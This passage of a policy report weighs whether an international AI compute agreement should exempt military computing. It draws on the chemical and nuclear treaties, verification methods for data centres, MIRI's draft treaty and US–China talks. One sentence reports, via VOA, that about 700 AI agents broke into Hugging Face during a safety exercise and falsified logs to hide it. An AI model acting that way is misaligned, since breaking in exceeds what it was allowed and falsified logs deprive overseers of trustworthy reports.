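The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention allows no class of states to keep the banned weapons and has no general military exemption, but armed forces may make small amounts of nerve agents for protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. A member may hold no more than one tonne of the most dangerous agents for all permitted purposes. It must declare the main laboratory that makes them and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

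Any member can also request a "challenge inspection" at any site in another member's territory, including a military base. The inspected state cannot refuse, but it can use managed access, which lets it remove secret papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit how many buildings the inspectors enter, as long as the inspectors choose which ones. If it keeps them out of a room, it has to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing illegal is there.

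The OPCW's ordinary equipment also includes something like an information barrier. When inspectors analyse a sample, they can set the software to report only chemicals relevant to the convention. A company or army laboratory can then show that no sarin is present without revealing what else it makes.

In the convention's first 25 years, no member asked for a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how effective managed access would be in a real dispute. American law also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and using that power would restore much of the exemption that the treaty left out. Routine inspections have a better record. OPCW inspectors watched governments destroy more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, some of it at military depots, and the last declared stock was gone by July 2023.

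A compute agreement could copy the basic rule of the Chemical Weapons Convention by banning certain training runs for everyone and giving the armed forces a small, declared allowance for defensive research. Copying the convention's inspection methods would be harder. A chemical plant can protect secrets by covering equipment and logging off computers because inspectors are looking for chemicals, but inspectors at a data centre would be there to inspect the computers.

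### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapt an IAEA framework to compute. They separate checking what a state has declared from finding what it has not. For a defence ministry that declares a cluster of 50,000 accelerators, an inspectorate would have four questions:

- Did the cluster really do the jobs that the ministry declared?
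- Did those jobs comply with the agreement?
- Did the cluster do anything else of significant size?
- Does the ministry have another large cluster that it has not declared?

A sensible cheat would look for the weakest of these checks. If inspectors had a 90% chance of detecting a breach on three questions and a 20% chance on the fourth, they would have about a 20% chance of catching a deliberate violation.

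An exemption for the ministry's cluster would remove the first three questions but not the fourth. If inspectors found an unlisted hall full of accelerators on an army base, they could not tell whether it was exempt or illegal. States would therefore have to declare exempt sites at least to the inspectorate, even if nobody published the list. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, despite the risk that the other side would target them.

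The framework applies to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Neither the framework nor most of the methods for enforcing it would catch a ministry that adapted a commercial model on a few hundred chips.

### Six layers of checks at a military site

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions. The table adds a judgement of how well each would work at a closed military site, based mostly on the weaknesses they identify.

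| Layer | How it works | Prospects at a military site |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Each chip signs a record of the code and data it used | Poor for now, because the military controls the chips and could tamper with them |
| Network taps | Separate devices record a sample of the data passing between chips | Poor, because the inspectorate needs unencrypted data or the keys |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted chips repeat parts of the declared work | Fair for meters, poor for repeating secret work |
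| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations confidentially | Weak, because the military can limit the work to a few vetted people |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff within an agreed scope | Weak for the same reason |
| National intelligence | States use spies, satellites and intercepted communications | Good for states with strong agencies, which already watch military sites |

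Records signed by the chips would give inspectors the clearest view of what the chips had done, but Baker and colleagues think the security features in today's chips are unlikely to withstand a determined state. Researchers and the companies found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies in 2024. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

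Some versions of these chips would also block forbidden jobs, or slow down without regular permission from the inspectorate. No army is likely to accept an off switch that a foreign body controls. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version in which the state grants its own permissions and the inspectorate only sees that it has done so.

Meters are less intrusive because they can stay outside the network. If the declared jobs accounted for nearly all of a cluster's power use, little would be left for a secret training run. But the method is imprecise, and a 5% error matters more as the stock grows. In a 30-day month, 5% of the work of 10,000 accelerators comes to about 5 × 10^23 operations, at the speed assumed earlier for an exempt stock. A ministry hiding work within that margin would need about 19 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, or six days if it had a million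 accelerators.

Baker and colleagues propose repeating part of the declared work on a small "trusted cluster" that both sides secure. The inspectorate would supply and guard the chips, while the inspected state would control everything that left the building. The ministry would send in its model, code and data, and only a verdict would come out. This is close to an information barrier and has the same two problems, leaks and rigged results.

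Inspectors would also have to check that the ministry has submitted the right model. A plutonium part gives off radiation that an instrument can measure directly, but Help Net Security notes that a model's weights and code give no such external signal. The ministry could submit a harmless model and withhold the forbidden one, so inspectors would have to match the submitted files to the work the cluster had done.

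For military compute, the most promising technical method may be to limit the data that flows in and out of each group of chips, so that the groups cannot train a large model together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links inside it and only a slow link to the outside. Inspectors would need to check the cables and equipment, but not the jobs or any code.

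An army might accept the removal of fast links from clusters that only run models, such as those used for translation or sorting intelligence. This would not help with clusters the army wanted for training, and better methods of training across slow connections could weaken it. Inspectors would also have to return or leave cameras behind, because technicians could restore the links after an inspection.

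### Keeping data centres away from sensitive sites

Some objections to inspection concern a data centre's surroundings more than its computers. An inspector visiting a data centre on a missile base may see the missiles, so the base commander has a reason to refuse her even if the data centre is harmless. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible.

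Britain did much the same with plutonium in 1998. Most of the 0.3 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium it no longer needed was at Aldermaston, where it makes its warheads. The government said it would move this material to civilian stores and put it under safeguards there, so that inspectors would not have to enter the weapons site.

A compute agreement could forbid new clusters above a certain size on missile bases, at weapons laboratories and in intelligence headquarters. Governments would find this rule easiest to apply if they wrote it before anyone built the data centres. It would also make hidden clusters easier to identify, since any large one that inspectors found on such a site would be a violation whatever it was doing.

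The rule would conflict with the location test, which exempts compute on a closed military site. It could also endanger civilians if armed forces responded by renting space in commercial data centres, as the strikes in the Gulf showed. The safest arrangement would probably be to house military computing in separate buildings, away from both weapons and civilian customers. Armed forces may still have good reasons to keep some computers on their bases, such as protecting them from attack or working when outside connections fail.

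### What exists and what is still a proposal

In the Oxford report, Harack and colleagues estimate that nobody could reliably verify rules on the computing done in data centres today, but that it would be possible after five years of serious effort. States would need to install purpose-built checking devices in data centres and set up a jointly verified data centre for running tests on secret material. The estimate assumes that armed forces and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover it. Harack and colleagues describe verification for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" now and expect it would still be limited after the five years.

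The five years would start only when governments began to pay for the work. In early 2025, according to Baker and colleagues, most of the specific technical problems were getting little or no attention. The grants they mention total $4.1 million in 2024, with another $2 million to $10 million expected later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a shorter timeline for one device, a secure processor attached to each chip, which engineers could probably design and test in under two years and then fit to existing chips.

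Some tools for such checks exist besides chip counts and cameras. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have released or announced chips with "confidential computing", which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used the technique in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that the technique is probably not secure against every state.

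Trials with a cooperative company are also easier than inspections of a rival's army. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, August 2026) reports that researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks. It says that whether such methods could protect secrets in a whole monitoring system facing a hostile state "remains conjecture". There is no public example of a government letting foreign inspectors check its military AI compute by any of the methods above.

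*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that better access can often make up for missing technology. An inspectorate without secure devices could send people to inspect sites in person. That may work for commercial data centres, but armed forces are the least likely to grant such access, so verifying military compute depends most on secure devices, which nobody has finished developing.

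Even finished devices might be unwelcome, because a tap or sensor could contain hidden spying equipment, and even without such equipment its readings could reveal secrets. Daley notes that a series of summary reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. An adversary could store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. Baker and colleagues suggest simple devices with published designs, identical for all parties and disconnected from the internet, with some chosen at random to be taken apart. These precautions protect better against hidden equipment than against what a device's ordinary readings could reveal.

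Daley expects these problems to make each other worse. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying, and opponents of the agreement in the rival state use that uncertainty to demand more access. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Governments that cannot agree on how to check military compute could likewise leave it out of an agreement.

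## Who would be exempted, and what the exemption would buy

Leaving military compute out would be the quickest way to finish an agreement. The argument for doing it on purpose has three premises:

- The major powers will not join an agreement that covers their armed forces.
- An agreement that covers only civilian compute is better than none.
- The exempt compute does not hold the main danger.

The exemption is unnecessary if the major powers would join without it. It defeats the agreement if the dangerous activity takes place on exempt compute, or moves there after the signing.

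### Whether the major powers would stay out

The NPT's exemption for weapon states did not bring every powerful state into the treaty. The five weapon states have never had to open a weapons plant to the IAEA, which may be evidence that powerful states insist on an exemption. But France and China could have joined as weapon states in 1968 and waited until 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan, which the treaty would have treated as states without weapons, never joined.

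Nuclear powers have also let inspectors onto military sites when they got the same access in return. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) collects examples as precedents for its own draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty allowed inspectors to watch the gates of former missile plants for thirteen years. They could weigh any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile and x-ray some of those vehicles, but they could not go inside the plants. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their strategic weapons were, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few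 years.

Under START, each side accepted inspectors because it wanted to inspect the other. The weapon states' voluntary offers involved no such trade. They came from the 1967 pledge to share the commercial burden of inspections, and Washington would have learned nothing about Soviet warhead factories by letting the IAEA into an American one. A compute agreement between rivals would offer the same kind of trade as START.

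Defenders of an exemption can reply that inspectors at a missile plant's gate would learn about little except missiles, whereas an inspector in an intelligence agency's data centre might learn whom the agency was spying on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that defence exclusions like the one in the EU's AI Act recur across its sample. Governments often do not publish their separate rules for defence, so outsiders cannot tell whether a government has secret rules or none.

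A military exemption might not satisfy the United States either. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his administration's preferred term for AI. A president with that view would object to limits on American companies even if the treaty exempted the Pentagon.

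The nuclear record therefore supports only part of the premise. Governments resist showing secret work to foreigners, but some have accepted strict limits on their armed forces. Drafters could address the concern about secrecy with lighter checks and apply the same limit to everyone.

### Whether covering only civilian compute would help

President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. American alliances and pressure explain some of the difference, but the NPT probably also helped, even though it left the existing arsenals alone. Its drafters wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and its inspections covered the countries that might have tried to build it.

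The MIRI Technical Governance Team similarly argues that an AI agreement can work without worldwide adoption if its members control advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing, because they could then deny these to a country that stayed out. But this leverage would not work on an exempt programme inside a member state. The other members cannot withhold chips from a defence ministry that already has them and has permission to use them as it likes.

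Covering only companies would still include most of today's largest clusters and give inspectors practice. Whether the benefit lasted would depend on how strict the limit was. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, about a tenth of the European Union's threshold for high-impact models. The exempt stock of 40,000 accelerators considered earlier could perform that many operations in about 17 hours, and about 500 times that many in a year.

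A cap on exempt chips would have to be very low to prevent this. At the same assumed speed, a ministry with more than about 80 accelerators could finish a run banned under a strict limit within a year. If the limit were 10^26 operations, the cap could be about 8,000. Most armed forces would find 80 chips useless, so under a strict limit any exemption large enough for them to want would also be large enough for a banned run.

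Partial coverage could also be worse than none. If companies had to stop at 10^24 operations, the best-paid AI work above that level would be in government programmes, and researchers and contractors would follow it. Each government would suspect its rival of secretly doing the work its companies no longer could. A race between companies, which publish a good deal about their models, could become a race between secret programmes. This is a forecast, and nuclear history gives it only weak support. The world had roughly 40,000 nuclear warheads when the NPT opened for signature in 1968 and about 70,000 in 1986, but the treaty didn't cause that growth.

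### Where the danger would be

The NPT could leave out the most dangerous nuclear sites because its purpose was to stop the spread of weapons. Whether a compute agreement could do the same depends on which danger its members want to prevent.

The United States and China both worry about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Exempting an army's data centres would leave little of that danger uncovered, provided that the army guards its models well, but it would leave uncovered nearly all of the danger from AI that picks targets or speeds up a war.

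Researchers disagree about how closely military danger tracks compute. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that an adversary can build dangerous military tools from specialised data, efficient algorithms and ordinary hardware, so limits based on the compute used for leading language models miss them. On that view, exempting a ministry's large clusters gives up little protection against such tools, because the limit would not have stopped them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) hypothesises instead that compute tracks specific risks more closely in military uses than in AI generally. It calls for monitoring the compute that countries use to develop military AI, but it does not claim to have shown the link, and it makes the case for limits conditional on further research.

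Neither argument covers the danger that most worries Scher and colleagues, that somebody trains a system nobody can control. That risk is greatest wherever the largest training runs take place. If only the exempt programmes were allowed to do those runs, the agreement would ban the more visible ones and permit the hidden ones. Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret state AI facilities exist today, but think governments may build them as they recognise what is at stake.

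An exemption would also make accidents harder to learn about. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. A defence ministry with a similar accident would have good reasons to keep quiet. The victims could be in any country, whereas plutonium in an exempt store stays where it is unless somebody moves it.

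MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft warns that states that take the danger of superintelligence seriously may attack others that are trying to build it. An exemption would not protect a programme from a rival that thought the programme was close to succeeding.

Defenders of the exemption could reply that a limit on civilian training would also hold back armies that rely on commercial models. That is a good argument as long as defence ministries train no large models. It supports exempting ministries when they run or lightly adapt models, but keeping their large training runs under the common limit. A ministry that refused those terms would be admitting that it wants the option of a large run.

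### What India's exemption cost

India is the clearest case of a bargained exemption after the rules were in place. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which coordinates its members' export controls, was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. In 1992 its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel to countries other than the five weapon states only if all the buyer's nuclear material was under safeguards. India would not accept this condition, so the Bush administration asked the group for an exception. The NSG decides by consensus, and its 45 member governments agreed to the exception on 6 September 2008.

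Under the waiver, members may sell India reactors, fuel and other controlled items for peaceful use in its safeguarded civilian plants. India had promised to separate those plants from its military ones, sign an Additional Protocol, control its exports and not spread enrichment or reprocessing technology. It also promised to continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests and to support talks on a treaty to end production of fissile material for weapons.

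The waiver has no expiry date and would not end automatically if India tested a bomb. A worried member can only ask the others to consult. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and a few other members had wanted automatic termination after a test and a ban on selling India enrichment and reprocessing technology. They gave way under American pressure, after India's foreign minister publicly repeated the promise about testing. In 2011 the group barred sales of that technology to countries outside the NPT, so these members got part of what they had wanted.

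Washington had already failed to get safeguards on every power reactor or an end to Indian production for weapons, and it did not get much business either. India wrote in September 2008 that it intended to build at least 10,000 MW of American reactors. But by June 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service, American companies had not started nuclear trade with India, partly because Indian law could make suppliers liable for accidents. France signed an agreement with India less than four weeks after the waiver, and a French company delivered 300 tonnes of uranium. The United States bore most of the diplomatic burden, but the waiver left decisions on trade with India almost entirely to individual governments, so others could sell first.

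Supporters said that the deal put more Indian reactors under permanent safeguards, tied a responsible exporter to the group's rules and drew India closer to the United States. Congress approved it by 298 to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate. Critics said that it gave India nuclear trade, the main reward for accepting full safeguards, in return for partial ones. Countries such as Japan and Brazil had accepted full safeguards.

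The deal weakened the rule, though it has not led other states to abandon the NPT, the outcome its critics feared most. In 2010 NPT members urged one another to keep their exports in line with the treaty's requirement for safeguards, while several of them were negotiating sales to India.

Pakistan asked for the same treatment. The United States refused, citing the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's network, which had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. China sold Pakistan more reactors anyway, claiming that the contracts predated its joining the NSG in 2004. Since 2009, Pakistan has blocked talks on a treaty to end production of fissile material, arguing that the treaty would lock in India's larger stock. India's promise to support the treaty has therefore had little effect. In 2016 both countries applied to join the NSG. Pakistan wants criteria that apply to every state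 outside the NPT, and China opposed admitting India alone.

The same thing could happen with chips. Suppose the countries that supply advanced chips sell them only to states that declare every large cluster, then exempt an ally with 50,000 undeclared military accelerators. The ally's neighbour would ask for an exemption too. If the suppliers refused, another chipmaking state could use the first exemption as its excuse to sell. Suppliers would do better to publish the conditions before anyone applied, including what would end an exemption, such as a banned training run.

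### Which states would qualify

The NPT's cut-off of 1 January 1967 was useful because it had already passed when the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, so no country could race to meet it. It was also simple to apply, because other countries can usually detect a nuclear explosion. China had qualified a little over two years before the cut-off. The treaty has no procedure for admitting a sixth weapon state, and all five existing weapon states would have to approve an amendment to add one.

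AI has no comparable event. The table compares rules that drafters might use.

| Rule for exemption | Who would probably qualify | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody in the state trained a model above a set size before a past date | The United States, China and perhaps a few others | Companies trained the models, not governments |
| The state holds more than a set number of accelerators | The United States, China and anyone who buys enough | States would buy chips to qualify |
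| The NPT recognises the state as having nuclear weapons | The existing five | The list has nothing to do with AI |
| The treaty names the state | Whoever has most power in the negotiations | Outsiders would see no principle in it |
| Every member gets the same allowance | Everyone | Allies could pool their allowances |

If exemptions were based on past training, the number of countries that qualified would depend heavily on the compute threshold. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, so a low threshold could admit quite a few countries, while a high one might admit only two. Giving every member the same allowance would avoid creating a privileged group, but 1,000 chips for each of 150 members would add up to 150,000 exempt chips, and the largest powers would probably want more than 1,000 each.

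States without an exemption would want something in return for accepting any such rule. Under the NPT, the states without nuclear weapons got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the weapon states would negotiate in good faith on disarmament. They also got a conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty should continue. That conference made the treaty permanent in 1995, and the states without weapons lost much of their bargaining power as a result.

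The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, still complains at NPT meetings that the weapon states have not kept their side of the bargain. It also objects to nuclear trade with states outside the treaty that do not accept full safeguards. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons for everyone, and no state with nuclear weapons has joined it.

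Countries without an AI exemption would probably ask for reliable access to AI services they were not allowed to develop. They might also want a timetable for shrinking the exemptions and a promise that exempt systems would not be used to attack them. The NPT's disarmament promise has no timetable, which is one reason for complaints about it. Exemptions that lapsed unless members voted to renew them could protect smaller states better.

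### How draft agreements treat military compute

Recent drafts from MIRI do not exempt armed forces. Under the 2025 text by Scher and colleagues, states would have 120 days to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and would then update the list every 90 days. The ban on training above 10^24 operations has no military exception. A state would also need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would have to be physically present, before starting any run above 10^22 operations. A cluster of 40,000 accelerators would reach that threshold in about ten minutes. Both a French army laboratory and the Pentagon would therefore need Chinese consent to train even a fairly small model.

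Article VII covers checks on how states use their chips, and paragraph 5 lets the treaty's technical body vary these checks according to how sensitive a site is to national security. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners. The commentary says that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and that their data centres may exceed the 16-chip limit while having nothing to do with AI. It says that somebody must still verify that these centres are unrelated to AI, and that different treatment could harm the agreement if members think the treatment is unfair.

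Paragraph 3 is much stricter and requires a cluster's AI hardware to stay switched off if inspectors cannot get enough assurance about the cluster. Together, the two paragraphs let a ministry choose less intrusive checks only if those checks work. Since the devices for checking secret work are unfinished, many military clusters might have to shut down at first. Scher and colleagues do not explain how they would persuade an army to accept that.

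The draft may also create a privileged group in another way. The United States and China would be the only initial members of its executive council, each with a veto over the technical body. The council approves challenge inspections and can act only by consensus, so under this wording either power might be able to block an inspection of its own bases, while a third country could not. The draft compares the council to the IAEA's board, but that board has 35 members, none of whom can block a vote alone.

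*Article VII* of a related draft, on the website of the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same clause on sensitive sites but omits the detail about foreign visitors. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would prohibit the "civilian or military" development of dangerous AI. No government has adopted any of these texts, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist yet.

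### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The American and Chinese governments have talked about military uses of AI, but apparently not about military compute. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After a summit that month, the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

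Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's description in November of the dialogue's purpose. The two countries would warn each other of serious incidents, exchange good practice on testing models before release, and discuss keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Experts told VOA they expected a system for reporting incidents but no comprehensive rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its big AI companies report incidents. A channel that depends on company reports would not cover an accident in an army's own laboratory unless the army chose to report it.

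Trump and Xi Jinping went a little further when they met in Shenzhen in November. According to Bessent, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, they agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. It is broader than the November 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it concerns who gives orders, so an army could comply while training models of any size. Neither government has offered the other a way to check its compliance.

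The two governments are still competing on chips. On 16 November, four days before Bessent spoke about the agreement, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

The Chinese and US militaries have their own talks. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports a meeting on crisis communication in Washington in early November and another on safety at sea later that month, and mentions no discussion of AI at either. If the governments ever wanted to compare totals of military compute, defence officials would probably have to join the dialogue, which began among trade negotiators.
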